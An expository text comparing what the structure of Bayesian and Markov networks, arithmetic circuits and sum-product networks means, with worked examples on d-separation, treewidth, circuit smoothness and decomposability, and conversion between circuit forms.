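# What the structure of a probabilistic model means: graphical models, arithmetic circuits and sum-product networks compared

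## What does the graph of a graphical model say?

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables. Listing these probabilities soon becomes unmanageable, since thirty yes-or-no variables already have more than a billion combinations. Researchers in statistics and artificial intelligence therefore look for more compact ways to write a distribution down, several of which are graphs, or sets of nodes with edges between them. In a graphical model, which Judea Pearl's 1988 book on plausible inference made standard in AI, each node is a variable. In an arithmetic circuit, which Adnan Darwiche developed in the early 2000s to answer questions about graphical models quickly, the inner nodes are additions and multiplications. A sum-product network, which Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos proposed in 2011, also consists of sums and products, and is usually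 learned from data. Arithmetic circuits and sum-product networks are together called probabilistic circuits, or circuits for short.

Any distribution over a finite set of discrete variables can be written as a graphical model, an arithmetic circuit or a sum-product network, but the graphs don't all mean the same thing. The edges of a graphical model concern which variables depend on which. An edge in a circuit means that one number is used to calculate another, and in a learned sum-product network the sums are usually mixtures over unnamed components. To tell what a learned model's structure reveals about the world, a reader has to know which kind of graph it is. Graphical models come first here because their graphs have an exact meaning that has been studied for decades, and because even that meaning is narrower than the drawings suggest.

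### A table with four numbers

The full list of probabilities is called the joint distribution. The smallest interesting case has two variables, each 0 or 1. Let X1 be 1 on days when it rains in one town, and X2 be 1 on days when it rains in the next town along the valley.

| | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| X1 = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

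The totals are the answers to marginal queries, that is, the probabilities of values for some variables with all the others summed out. For example, it rains in the first town on half of all days, whatever the weather in the other. Dividing a cell by its row or column total gives a conditional probability. When it rains in the first town, the chance of rain in the other is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 overall. Two variables are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Here that would require every cell to equal the product of its row and column totals, 0.25, but the cell for rain in both towns is 0.4, so X1 and X2 are dependent.

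Conditional independence is independence once the values of other variables are fixed. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) for all values where y and z can occur together. Suppose that on 30% of days a front brings rain to both towns, on another 30% high pressure keeps both dry, and on the remaining 40% each town independently has a 50% chance of rain. Both towns are then wet on 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4 of all days, and the other three cells also match the table. Once the type of day is known, rain in one town doesn't change the probability of rain in the other, so X1 and X2 are conditionally independent given the type of day.

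If nobody recorded the type of day, it is a latent variable, which is part of the model but never observed in the data. The four numbers in the table do not determine how common each type of day is or how likely rain is on each. For example, two equally common types of day, with a chance of rain in each town of about 0.89 on one and 0.11 on the other, produce the same table.

Two variables can be independent for one value of a third variable and dependent for another. An umbrella seller's takings, for example, depend on the weather when the stall is open but not when it is shut. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 1996) formally defines this as context-specific independence.

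### Leaving edges out

Any joint distribution can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, P(X1) × P(X2 | X1) × P(X3 | X1, X2) and so on, with each variable conditioned on all those before it. This factorization assumes nothing about the distribution. A Bayesian network simplifies it by removing some of the conditioning variables. Its graph is directed and acyclic, meaning that its edges are arrows and no path along them leads back to its start. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and the joint distribution is the product, over all variables, of P(variable | its parents). Each conditioning variable that was removed therefore corresponds to an arrow missing from the graph.

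The graph X1 → X2 works for the rain table. P(X1 = 1) is 0.5 and X2 agrees with X1 with probability 0.8, so multiplying them gives the table's 0.4. The graph with no arrow fails because it would make every cell 0.25. The graph with the arrow can also represent a table with 0.25 in every cell, if X2 has the same probabilities whether X1 is 0 or 1. In fact, X1 → X2 fits every possible table over two variables, so the graph restricts the table only when the arrow is missing, which requires X1 and X2 to be independent.

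A slightly larger network makes this more useful. Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, describe an invented family of mice. M records whether the breeders have genetically modified both parents for extra weight, which they do half the time. A and B are the weights of the father and the mother, each two grams heavier if modified, plus some random variation. C is the weight of their offspring, the average of A and B plus variation, and D is the weight of the offspring's own offspring, C plus variation. The arrows are M → A, M → B, A → C, B → C and C → D, so the joint distribution is

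P(M) × P(A | M) × P(B | M) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | C).

Five of the ten pairs of variables have no arrow between them, and these missing arrows encode the graph's independence assumptions. There is no arrow from M to C, so the modification has no bearing on the offspring's weight once the parents' weights are known. There is no arrow between A and B, so the parents' weights are independent given M. Both follow from the general rule that a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The missing arrows also reduce the number of parameters. If all five variables were binary, a full table would need 31 free numbers, while the local tables need 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11.

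### Chains, forks and colliders

These local statements imply others, and a criterion called d-separation finds all those that follow from the graph alone. It traces paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether each node along the way blocks the path. The mouse example includes every case.

In the chain A → C → D, the father's weight (A) is informative about the grandchild's (D), but only through the offspring's (C). If we know C, learning A tells us nothing more about D. In general, observing a node in the middle of a chain blocks the path.

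A ← M → B is a fork. The two parents are unrelated, but their weights have a correlation of 0.5 across all families because both parents in a modified pair tend to be heavy. Among families with the same value of M, the correlation is zero, because observing the middle of a fork also blocks the path.

A → C ← B is a collider, where two arrowheads meet. A collider blocks a path until someone observes it or one of its descendants, so observation has the reverse effect here. With M held fixed, the parents' weights are uncorrelated. When C is held fixed as well, their correlation becomes −0.2, because for an offspring of a given weight, a light father makes a heavy mother more likely. Weighing only the grandchild D also links A and B. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) gives the example of a doctoral student whose experiments give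 poor results, either because the theory is flawed or because the code has a bug. The two possibilities are independent beforehand, but after the poor results, finding a bug makes a flawed theory less likely.

In general, given a set of observed variables, a path is open if none of its chain or fork nodes is observed and each of its colliders is observed or has an observed descendant. The set d-separates two variables when no path between them is open. Butz, Oliveira and Peharz (2019) note in *Sum-Product Network Decompilation* that a computer can check this in time linear in the size of the graph.

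If a distribution factorises along a graph, every d-separation in the graph is an independence in the distribution. An open path means only that the variables may depend on each other, and that they do for some choice of the model's parameters. Boutilier and colleagues point out that d-separation finds every independence that the structure forces but cannot detect those that hold only because of particular parameter values.

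### One distribution, many correct graphs

A graph is an I-map (independence map) of a distribution if every independence one can read from it by d-separation holds in the distribution. The graph need not show all of the distribution's independences, or any of them. As Squires and Uhler observe, the complete graph, with an edge between every pair of variables, has no d-separations and so is an I-map of every distribution. It therefore gives no information about which independences a particular distribution has.

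We want a minimal I-map, in which removing any edge would imply a false independence. Boutilier et al. and Butz et al. build minimality into their definitions of a Bayesian network. The presence of an edge therefore has some meaning, though a weaker one than it seems.

Squires and Uhler show why with a second graph for the same mice. Its arrows are C → A, C → B, A → B, A → M, B → M and C → D. This graph has six edges where the original has five, but it is also a minimal I-map, so removing any one arrow would imply a false independence. It has an arrow between the father's weight and the mother's, which the original lacks. The mice are the same, but the offspring now comes first in the order of conditioning, and since the parents' weights are dependent given C, the factorisation needs an edge to carry that dependence. Someone who saw only the second graph might conclude that the two unrelated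 parents have some direct connection, but the edge means only that the factorisation needs it when the variables are in this order.

A Markov network is a graphical model whose edges have no arrowheads. Its distribution is proportional to a product of non-negative functions, which need not be probabilities. Each function is defined on a group of variables that are all joined to one another. The rain table needs only one function, which equals 4 when X1 and X2 agree and 1 when they differ. The four values add up to 10, and dividing them by 10 gives the table. Independences are easier to read from this graph than from one with arrows. Two sets of variables are independent given a third set if removing the third set's nodes disconnects them.

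Directed and undirected graphs can each show independence patterns that the other cannot. An undirected graph cannot represent a collider, where two variables are independent until someone observes their common effect. A directed acyclic graph cannot represent four variables in a ring, each joined to its two neighbours, where opposite corners are independent given the other two. Any directed acyclic graph with those four edges has a collider somewhere on the ring, which breaks one of the two independences. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (2010) notes more generally that for some distributions no directed acyclic graph can represent all the independences.

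Summing out a latent variable can easily leave a distribution that no directed acyclic graph fits exactly. For example, suppose h is unobserved in a → b ← h → c ← d. Among the other four variables, b and c are dependent, a is independent of c, and d is independent of b. An arrow from b to c would open a path from a to c, and an arrow from c to b would open a path from d to b, so either choice loses a true independence. Directed acyclic graphs are therefore not closed under marginalisation, as Heng, Hu and Sun (2026) note in *Decomposition for Bayesian Networks*.

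### Arrows that can be turned round

The graphs X1 → X2 and X2 → X1 both fit the rain table. The reversed graph uses the same numbers, a probability of 0.5 for rain in the second town and 0.8 that the first town's weather matches it. Bayes' rule always allows this reversal, because P(X1) × P(X2 | X1) and P(X2) × P(X1 | X2) both equal the joint probability P(X1, X2). Without some further assumption, no amount of data on the two towns could favour one arrow over the other.

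Graphs that have exactly the same d-separations are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, start with three variables. The chain a → b → c, the reversed chain a ← b ← c and the fork a ← b → c all imply only that a and c are independent given b, so any distribution that fits one of these graphs fits the others. The collider a → b ← c is not equivalent to them, because a and c are independent when b is unobserved and in general dependent when b is observed. They prove that, in general, two directed acyclic graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same set of colliders whose two parents are not linked.

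In the mouse example, the theorem fixes three of the five arrows. A → C ← B is a collider with unlinked parents, so every equivalent graph must have it. C → D cannot be reversed either, because D → C would create new colliders at C. The two links at M can point either way as long as they do not both point into M, which leaves three equivalent graphs. In one of them the father's weight comes before the genetic modification, and the modification before the mother's weight. This order makes no biological sense, but the graph encodes the same independences as the original, so reading arrows as cause and effect requires further assumptions or experimental interventions.

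### Independences the graph cannot show

If the graph is an I-map of the distribution, every d-separation in the graph is a conditional independence in the distribution. The distribution may also have independences that don't appear as d-separations. If all its independences appear, the distribution is called faithful to the graph.

Squires and Uhler describe the standard way for faithfulness to fail. X1 influences X4 along two paths, one through X2 and one through X3. All relations are linear with Gaussian noise, and the strength of the influence along each path is the product of its coefficients. If the coefficients are 1 and 1 on the path through X2, and 1 and −1 on the path through X3, the two influences cancel. X1 and X4 are then independent even though the graph has two open paths between them, so an open path does not guarantee dependence.

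Verma and Pearl call such coincidences "spurious independencies" and cite a proof that, under reasonable assumptions, they have measure zero. This means that an exact cancellation has probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random from a continuous range. The result is reassuring if one knows the distribution itself, but much less so if one has only a finite sample. Squires and Uhler consider a total influence of 0.0015 instead of zero, which is indistinguishable from a cancellation in a small data set. Methods that learn a graph from samples therefore tend to need the stronger assumption that dependences stay a certain distance away from zero, and the parameters that violate it can fill a large part of the space.

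In a deterministic system, there can be independences that the graph doesn't show even without a coincidence. For example, suppose a light has two switches and is on exactly when they are in different positions, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Each switch alone is independent of the light, though the two together determine it. The natural graph has an arrow from each switch to the light, and neither arrow can be removed, so the graph cannot show these independences.

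The graph also cannot show context-specific independences, and this limitation matters more than the others for what follows. Boutilier and colleagues take a binary variable X with three binary parents U, V and W, so the full table for X has eight rows. When U is true, the distribution of X is the same whatever V and W are, so five rows are enough. The graph must still keep all three arrows, because V and W matter when U is false. One can recover the independence by fixing U, deleting the arrows that no longer have any effect, and applying d-separation to the smaller graph, but identifying those arrows requires the table as well as the graph.

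### The price of a readable graph

A graphical model can be small and easy to read and still require a lot of computation to use. The naive way to answer a marginal query is to add up the probabilities of all combinations of the variables not in the query, and each additional binary variable doubles the number of combinations. The factorisation helps because it allows some sums to be done before all the factors are multiplied together.

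Suppose again that all five mouse variables are binary and we want the distribution of D. We can multiply the three local tables that involve M and sum out M, which leaves a table over A and B. Multiplying that by P(C | A, B) and summing out A and B leaves a table over C, and one more step gives the distribution of D. No step needs a table over more than three variables. Summing out C first would require a table over four variables, A, B, C and D. The amount of computation therefore depends on the order of summation, and the shape of the graph limits how much even the best order can reduce it.

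Treewidth measures that shape. For a Bayesian network, one first forms the moral graph by joining every pair of parents that share a child and dropping the arrowheads. One then adds edges until every loop of more than three nodes has a shortcut across it, keeping the largest group of mutually joined nodes as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that group minus one. A tree has treewidth 1 and the mouse network has 2. For a square grid of variables, as in a simple model of an image, the treewidth equals the number of variables along a side. Standard exact methods take time exponential in the treewidth and, for a fixed treewidth, linear in the size of the network.

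Many practical networks have a treewidth small enough for exact inference. Heng and colleagues estimated the treewidth of six benchmark networks and found values from 3, for the Child network, to 10 or 11, depending on the estimation method, for the Pigs network. With binary variables, a width of 11 means tables of about four thousand entries, which a computer can handle easily. The main message of a 2015 tutorial, *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models*, is that exact inference should not be ruled out automatically. But it is still infeasible for some networks, such as a 100 by 100 grid, which would need tables with more than 10^30 entries.

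In the worst case, exact marginal inference is #P-complete. This makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and harder than NP-hard problems such as deciding whether the formula has any solution. If each variable of the formula is a fair coin and further nodes compute the formula from the coins, the probability that the last node is true equals the number of solutions divided by the number of possible outcomes of the tosses. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) uses this connection to show that inference stays intractable in surprisingly restricted cases, and even when an approximate answer is enough.

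If treewidth is unbounded, exploiting some other feature of the graph probably cannot make inference efficient. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, translated constraint-satisfaction problems into Bayesian networks while leaving the treewidth nearly unchanged. They concluded that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how slow any solver for logical formulas must be. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, reached a similar conclusion for binary models on any class of graphs with unbounded treewidth, under their own hypotheses. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*,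 argue from a recent conjecture that deterministic algorithms need memory exponential in the treewidth.

All these negative results concern algorithms that must work for any numbers attached to the graph. Inference in a particular distribution may be far easier than its graph suggests, for instance because its tables contain many context-specific independences of the kind Boutilier and colleagues described. Circuits were built to exploit this. Lowd and Domingos explain in *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* that a circuit answers any marginal query in time linear in its size, and that it can stay small even when the treewidth of the corresponding network is very large. It does so by representing the calculation itself as a graph, whose edges, unlike those of a graphical model, do not stand for dependences between variables.

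## What does the structure of a circuit say?

A probabilistic circuit is a directed acyclic graph with inputs at the bottom, sums and products above them, and a single root node at the top. Each sum or product combines its children's numbers into one, and the number at the root is the probability. The rain table is small enough to turn into a circuit by hand, using the earlier mixture of fronts (30% of days), high pressure (30%) and unsettled days (40%). The two towns' weather is independent on unsettled days.

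The inputs of this circuit are indicators, one for each value of each variable. Let w1 be 1 if the first town may be wet and 0 if it may not, and let d1 be 1 if it may be dry and 0 if it may not. The indicators w2 and d2 do the same for the second town. The circuit is

0.3 × w1 × w2 + 0.3 × d1 × d2 + 0.4 × (0.5 × w1 + 0.5 × d1) × (0.5 × w2 + 0.5 × d2).

The root of the graph is a sum with three children, one for each type of day, and its edges have weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Each child is a product, and the product for unsettled days has two sums below it. The indicator w1 feeds both the product for fronts and one of those two sums, so the graph is not a tree.

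To answer a query, we set each indicator to 1 if its value is compatible with the values the query fixes, and to 0 otherwise. We then evaluate the circuit upwards from the inputs.

| Question | w1, d1 | w2, d2 | front | high pressure | unsettled | root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both towns wet? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| First town wet? | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anything at all? | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

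The first question is a full assignment, and its probability is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, which matches the table. The second is a marginal query that leaves the second town open, so both of that town's indicators are 1 and the circuit adds the two possibilities, also in one pass. Each pass uses every edge once, so the work is proportional to the number of edges.

Multiplying out the brackets gives

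0.4 × w1 × w2 + 0.1 × w1 × d2 + 0.1 × d1 × w2 + 0.4 × d1 × d2.

This expression, called the network polynomial, has one term for each full assignment, which is the assignment's probability multiplied by its indicators. It therefore has as many terms as the full table has entries, but a circuit can represent it without listing them all. *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2003) defined the polynomial for Bayesian networks and kept each coefficient as a product of conditional probabilities, such as 0.5 × 0.8 for the case where both towns are wet.

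He was mainly interested in its derivatives. Suppose we observe that the first town is wet, so that w1 = 1, d1 = 0 and the other two indicators are 1. The derivative with respect to w2 is 0.4 × w1 + 0.1 × d1 = 0.4, the probability that both towns are wet. Dividing this by the circuit's value, 0.5, gives 0.8, the probability of rain in the second town given rain in the first. The derivative with respect to d1 is 0.5, the value the circuit would have if the first town were dry. One downward pass computes all these derivatives, so an upward pass and a downward pass give the conditional probability of every value of every unobserved variable.

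### Right in every row, wrong in the total

Some graphs of sums and products answer marginal queries incorrectly. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (Choi and Darwiche, 2017) shows this with two small factors, which are tables of non-negative numbers that need not add up to 1.

| A | B | f1(A) | f2(A, B) | f1 × f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
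| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Write a for the indicator of A = 1 and ā for that of A = 0, and likewise b and b̄. The simplest circuit for the last column multiplies a circuit for f1 by a circuit for f2:

(a + 2ā) × (3ab + 4ab̄ + 5āb + 6āb̄).

For A = 0 and B = 1, the brackets are 2 and 5, and their product is 10, which is correct. The circuit is also correct for the other three rows. With all four indicators set to 1, it should return the total of the column, 3 + 4 + 10 + 12 = 29, but the brackets are now 3 and 18, and it returns 54.

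The extra 25 comes from terms such as a × 5āb, which appear when we multiply out the brackets and describe cases where A is both 1 and 0. In a full assignment either a or ā is 0, so these terms vanish. When all four indicators are 1, they add 5 + 6 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 25. Whether the circuit gives the right answer therefore depends on which variables are left open. For A = 1 with B left open, it correctly returns 7, but for B = 1 with A left open, it returns 24 instead of 13.

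Choi and Darwiche therefore separate two properties. A circuit computes a factor if its value is right for every full assignment, and it computes the factor's marginals if its value is also right for every partial assignment. They knew of no earlier work that made this distinction explicit. It matters because circuits with only the first property are easy to build. For any Bayesian or Markov network, we can write a circuit for each local table and multiply them together, in time linear in the size of the network. If the result always computed the marginals, exact inference would be easy, which would contradict the hardness results for graphical models.

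In this example the repair is also cheap. Splitting on A first gives

a × (3b + 4b̄) + 2ā × (5b + 6b̄),

and with all indicators at 1 this is 7 + 22 = 29.

### Three conditions

The repaired circuit differs from the faulty one in the scopes of its nodes. The scope of a node is the set of variables that have an indicator at or below it. A circuit is decomposable if the children of each product have disjoint scopes. The faulty circuit is not decomposable, because its top product has one child with scope {A} and another with scope {A, B}. In the repaired circuit, each product multiplies an indicator of A by a sum over B, so its children have disjoint scopes.

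A circuit is smooth if all the children of each sum have the same scope. Much of the literature on sum-product networks calls this property completeness. The repaired circuit is smooth because both children of its root have scope {A, B}. The faulty circuit is also smooth.

A circuit is deterministic if at most one child of each sum is non-zero for any full assignment. Some papers call this property selectivity. The repaired circuit is deterministic because a and ā are never both 1 in a full assignment. The rain circuit is not, because when both towns are wet the products for fronts and for unsettled days are both non-zero. Determinism makes it easy to find the most probable assignment, but it isn't needed for marginals. We can check smoothness and decomposability by listing scopes, but determinism also depends on which nodes are zero.

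### Why smooth and decomposable circuits get marginals right

Choi and Darwiche's proof uses complete subcircuits, an idea from Chan and Darwiche's *On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations* (2006). A complete subcircuit contains the root, one child of each sum it reaches and all the children of each product it reaches. Multiplying the numbers in the subcircuit gives its coefficient, and the indicators at the bottom form its term. The rain circuit has six complete subcircuits. One goes through the front branch and one through the high pressure branch, each with coefficient 0.3. The other four go through the unsettled branch, because each of its two small sums has two children, and these four each have coefficient 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1.

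In a decomposable circuit, the children of a product share no variables, so no term can contain two indicators of the same variable. In a smooth circuit, every child of a sum contains all of that sum's variables, so no term can be missing a variable. If a circuit has both properties, each term is a full assignment, with exactly one value for every variable. Several subcircuits may give the same assignment. For example, the assignment with both towns wet comes from the front branch with 0.3 and from the unsettled branch with 0.1.

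For any setting of the indicators, the circuit's value is the sum of the coefficients of the subcircuits whose indicators are all 1. The proof is by induction from the inputs upwards. The subcircuits of a sum node are those of all its children, so the children's totals add. A subcircuit of a product node combines one subcircuit from each child, so multiplying the children's totals gives one term for each combination, as in multiplying out brackets.

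The table entry for a full assignment is the sum of the coefficients of the subcircuits whose term is that assignment. The marginal for a partial assignment is the sum of the entries for all full assignments compatible with it, so it equals the sum of the coefficients of all subcircuits whose term is one of those full assignments.

The proof lists subcircuits, but evaluating the circuit doesn't require listing them. For example, a circuit for thirty independent binary variables can have a sum of two indicators for each variable and one product that multiplies the thirty sums. This circuit has 90 edges and more than a billion complete subcircuits, and a single pass over the edges adds up the coefficients of all the subcircuits.

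### What goes wrong without smoothness

Choi and Darwiche show why smoothness matters with two more circuits:

AC1 = ab + ā
AC2 = ab + ā × (b + b̄)

AC1 and AC2 are both decomposable and compute the same factor, which is 0 for A = 1 and B = 0, and 1 for the other three assignments. The marginal for A = 0 is therefore 2. AC2 returns 2, but AC1 returns 1 because its term ā does not include B, so it covers both rows with A = 0 but is counted only once.

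AC1 becomes AC2 when we multiply ā by b + b̄, which equals 1 for every full assignment. The same step can make any circuit smooth. Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, prove that it preserves decomposability and at most roughly squares the circuit's size. They conclude that decomposability really restricts what a small circuit can represent, while smoothness, which Peharz calls "a bit of a cosmetic property", hardly does.

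*Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2011) shows that a smooth circuit with contradictory terms can only overcount, as when it gives 54 instead of 29. A circuit without contradictory terms that is not smooth can only undercount, as when it gives 1 instead of 2. The errors can also cancel, as in the paper's circuit ½abb̄ + ½a, which is neither smooth nor decomposable but computes all of its marginals correctly.

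Smoothness and decomposability are therefore sufficient but not necessary for correct marginals. Martens and Medabalimi impose a slightly stronger requirement, that the marginals stay correct whatever simple functions of single variables replace the indicators. Apart from trivial cases such as weights of zero, a circuit meets this requirement exactly when it is smooth and decomposable. The cancelling example fails it because replacing b and b̄ with overlapping functions would break the cancellation.

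### What the weights mean

The weights in the repaired circuit can't be read as probabilities. The root has weight 1 on the branch for A = 1 and weight 2 on the branch for A = 0, but the table gives odds of 22 to 7 in favor of A = 0, slightly more than three to one. The odds also depend on the inner sums, whose weights add up to 7 for A = 1 and 11 for A = 0.

Normalising the weights moves this information to where a reader would look for it. *On Theoretical Properties of Sum-Product Networks* (Peharz, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that works from the bottom up. At each sum, it divides the weights by their total, then passes the total to the node's parents to compensate. A sum parent multiplies the weight on the connecting edge by the total, and a product parent passes the total further up. In the example, the inner weights become 3/7 and 4/7 on one side and 5/11 and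 6/11 on the other. The root's weights become 1 × 7 = 7 and 2 × 11 = 22, and dividing by their total, 29, gives 7/29 and 22/29. The first of these is now the probability that A = 1, and multiplying it by 3/7 gives 3/29, the correct probability for A = 1 and B = 1.

Rescaling each sum on its own would have given the root weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and so a different distribution, a mistake Peharz warns against. Correct normalisation changes neither the graph nor the distribution, as Peharz and colleagues and Martens and Medabalimi both prove. Circuits whose weights add up to 1 at each sum can therefore represent every distribution that circuits with arbitrary non-negative weights can. For the same reason, the weights of an unnormalised circuit should not be interpreted one at a time.

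### What a single node means

In a smooth and decomposable circuit with normalised weights, every node is a probability distribution over its scope. An indicator puts all its probability on one value. A product multiplies the distributions of its children, so variables in different children are independent under that product's distribution. A sum is a weighted average of its children's distributions, and people often interpret it as a hidden variable that selects one of the children.

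A circuit's structure directly shows that variables are independent in the whole distribution only if the root is a product. In the rain circuit, X1 and X2 are independent in the product for unsettled days, where all four combinations have probability 0.25, and trivially independent in the other two products, where the weather is certain. But they are dependent in the whole distribution, because averaging independent distributions usually produces a dependent one. Peharz notes that a mixture of Gaussians can approximate any density, even if all the variables are independent within each component.

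A sum does not imply dependence either. Suppose a sum gives equal weight to two products. In both, X1 is 1 with probability 0.5, while X2 is 1 with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Since X1 has the same distribution in both products, X1 and X2 are independent in their average.

The shape of the circuit isn't fixed by the distribution either. The circuit

0.5 × w1 × (0.8 × w2 + 0.2 × d2) + 0.5 × d1 × (0.2 × w2 + 0.8 × d2)

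gives the same four probabilities as the rain circuit with three types of day. It is also smooth and decomposable, but its root splits on the weather in the first town, and the unsettled days have disappeared. Someone who took the branches of the root for real kinds of day would come to different conclusions from the two circuits, and the data could not tell them which was right.

If a circuit's graph is smooth and decomposable, every marginal query takes a number of steps proportional to the number of edges, whatever the weights. For a graphical model, the corresponding guarantee comes from the treewidth of the graph. A graphical model's graph also implies a set of independences, which a circuit's graph does not.

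### From compiled networks to models in their own right

This difference arose because circuits began as a way to run graphical models. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that the standard inference algorithms for graphical models were in effect evaluating multilinear polynomials, in which no variable is squared. Darwiche's idea was to do the slow step once, by compiling a Bayesian network into a circuit, and then answer each question by evaluating the circuit. He originally wanted inference systems simple enough to run with few resources on many kinds of software and hardware. Compiling a network takes time proportional to the number of variables and exponential in the width of the order in which they are summed out. If the network contains context-specific independences, other methods can produce much smaller circuits.

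In these compiled circuits, the Bayesian network defines the distribution and the circuit only makes computing with it faster. In 2008, Lowd and Domingos began to learn arithmetic circuits directly from data. In 2011, Poon and Domingos asked under what general conditions a distribution's normalising constant is easy to compute, and they defined the distribution by the circuit itself, without requiring an underlying graphical model. The probability of a full assignment is the circuit's value for it, divided by the sum of its values for all full assignments.

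They mention an example that shows why one might want this: the uniform distribution over all strings of zeros and ones with an even number of ones. A circuit can go through the variables one at a time, keeping one running total for the strings so far with an even number of ones and another for those with an odd number. Each new variable needs two sums and four products, so a hundred variables need fewer than a thousand nodes. A Markov network over the same variables needs a function of all hundred. For any string with an odd number of ones, at least one function in the network must be zero. If that function ignored a variable, flipping the variable would leave the function at zero, and the resulting even string would wrongly have probability zero. Adding hidden variables for the running parity would avoid this, but those variables are not part of the data.

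By the late 2010s there were many such models with different names and drawing conventions. *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020), an unfinished manuscript that became a standard reference, proposed a single framework for them. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) defines circuits as graphs of input, sum and product units, where the inputs can be any functions that are easy to integrate. An input that is a distribution over one variable returns 1 when a question leaves that variable open, as a pair of indicators set to 1 would. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Leland and Choi, 2025) counts arithmetic circuits, sum-product networks and graphical models of bounded treewidth among the special cases. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic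 Circuits* (2026) uses what has become the default definition in work on learning. Inputs are distributions over single variables, and weights are non-negative and add up to 1 at each sum. The paper assumes smoothness and decomposability throughout.

Some recent theory uses a broader notion of a circuit, in which nodes no longer have to be distributions. With binary variables we can replace each "dry" indicator by 1 minus the "wet" one, which turns the rain polynomial into

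0.4 − 0.3 × x1 − 0.3 × x2 + 0.6 × x1 × x2.

To sum out a variable, we set it to ½ and double the result. For rain in the first town, x1 = 1 and x2 = ½ give 0.25, which doubles to 0.5. The polynomial has negative coefficients, so a sum in a circuit for it is not a weighted average. *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Broadrick, Zhang and Van den Broeck, 2024) proves that for binary variables we can convert a circuit for either polynomial into a circuit for the other with only a polynomial increase in size. Both kinds of circuit therefore make marginals easy for the same distributions, but we can read the sums as mixtures in only one of them.

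A small smooth and decomposable circuit guarantees that marginals are easy to compute, but some distributions with easy marginals have no such circuit. Martens and Medabalimi construct a simple distribution over n variables whose marginals take about n^1.19 steps to compute, but which no smooth and decomposable circuit of polynomial size can represent, whatever its depth. Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, prove a similar result for the broader class of circuits that allow negative numbers, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

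## Are sum-product networks and arithmetic circuits the same model?

If every variable has finitely many values, a sum-product network and a smooth, decomposable arithmetic circuit are two ways of writing the same model. They differ in where the parameters go. An arithmetic circuit has all its parameters at the bottom, next to the indicators, and its sums are unweighted. A sum-product network has distributions over single variables at the bottom, and its other parameters are weights on the edges below the sums. The rain circuit in the previous section was a hybrid, with indicators at the bottom and weights on the edges.

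Rooshenas and Lowd (2014), in *Learning Sum-Product Networks with Direct and Indirect Variable Interactions*, state the equivalence as two propositions, both for discrete domains:

- Every smooth and decomposable arithmetic circuit has an equivalent sum-product network with no more nodes or edges.
- Every sum-product network has an equivalent arithmetic circuit with at most a linear increase in the number of edges.

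The propositions cover sum-product networks under a definition that includes only smooth and decomposable graphs. Poon and Domingos's original definition also allowed some products whose children share variables.

### Converting the rain table and back

A sum-product network for the rain table needs seven nodes (one sum, two products and four leaves) and six edges. The sum is the root and gives each product a weight of 0.5. In one product, X1 is certainly 1 and X2 is 1 with probability 0.8. In the other, X1 is certainly 0 and X2 is 1 with probability 0.2.

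Rooshenas (2017), in *Learning Tractable Graphical Models*, gives recipes for both directions. To get an arithmetic circuit, we create the four indicators w1, d1, w2 and d2, and then replace each leaf with a sum over the values of its variable, where each term is a parameter times an indicator. The leaf with probability 0.8 becomes 0.8 × w2 + 0.2 × d2, and the leaf with probability 0.2 becomes 0.2 × w2 + 0.8 × d2. The leaf in which X1 is certainly 1 becomes 1 × w1 + 0 × d1, which is just w1, and the other X1 leaf becomes d1. Finally, we take the two weights off the root's edges and make each of them an extra factor in the product below. The result is

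0.5 × w1 × (0.8 × w2 + 0.2 × d2) + 0.5 × d1 × (0.2 × w2 + 0.8 × d2).

This is the formula from the previous section, with each number now its own leaf. The graph has 19 nodes and 20 edges. That is more than three times the original number of edges, but the proposition only bounds this ratio by a constant that does not depend on the size of the network.

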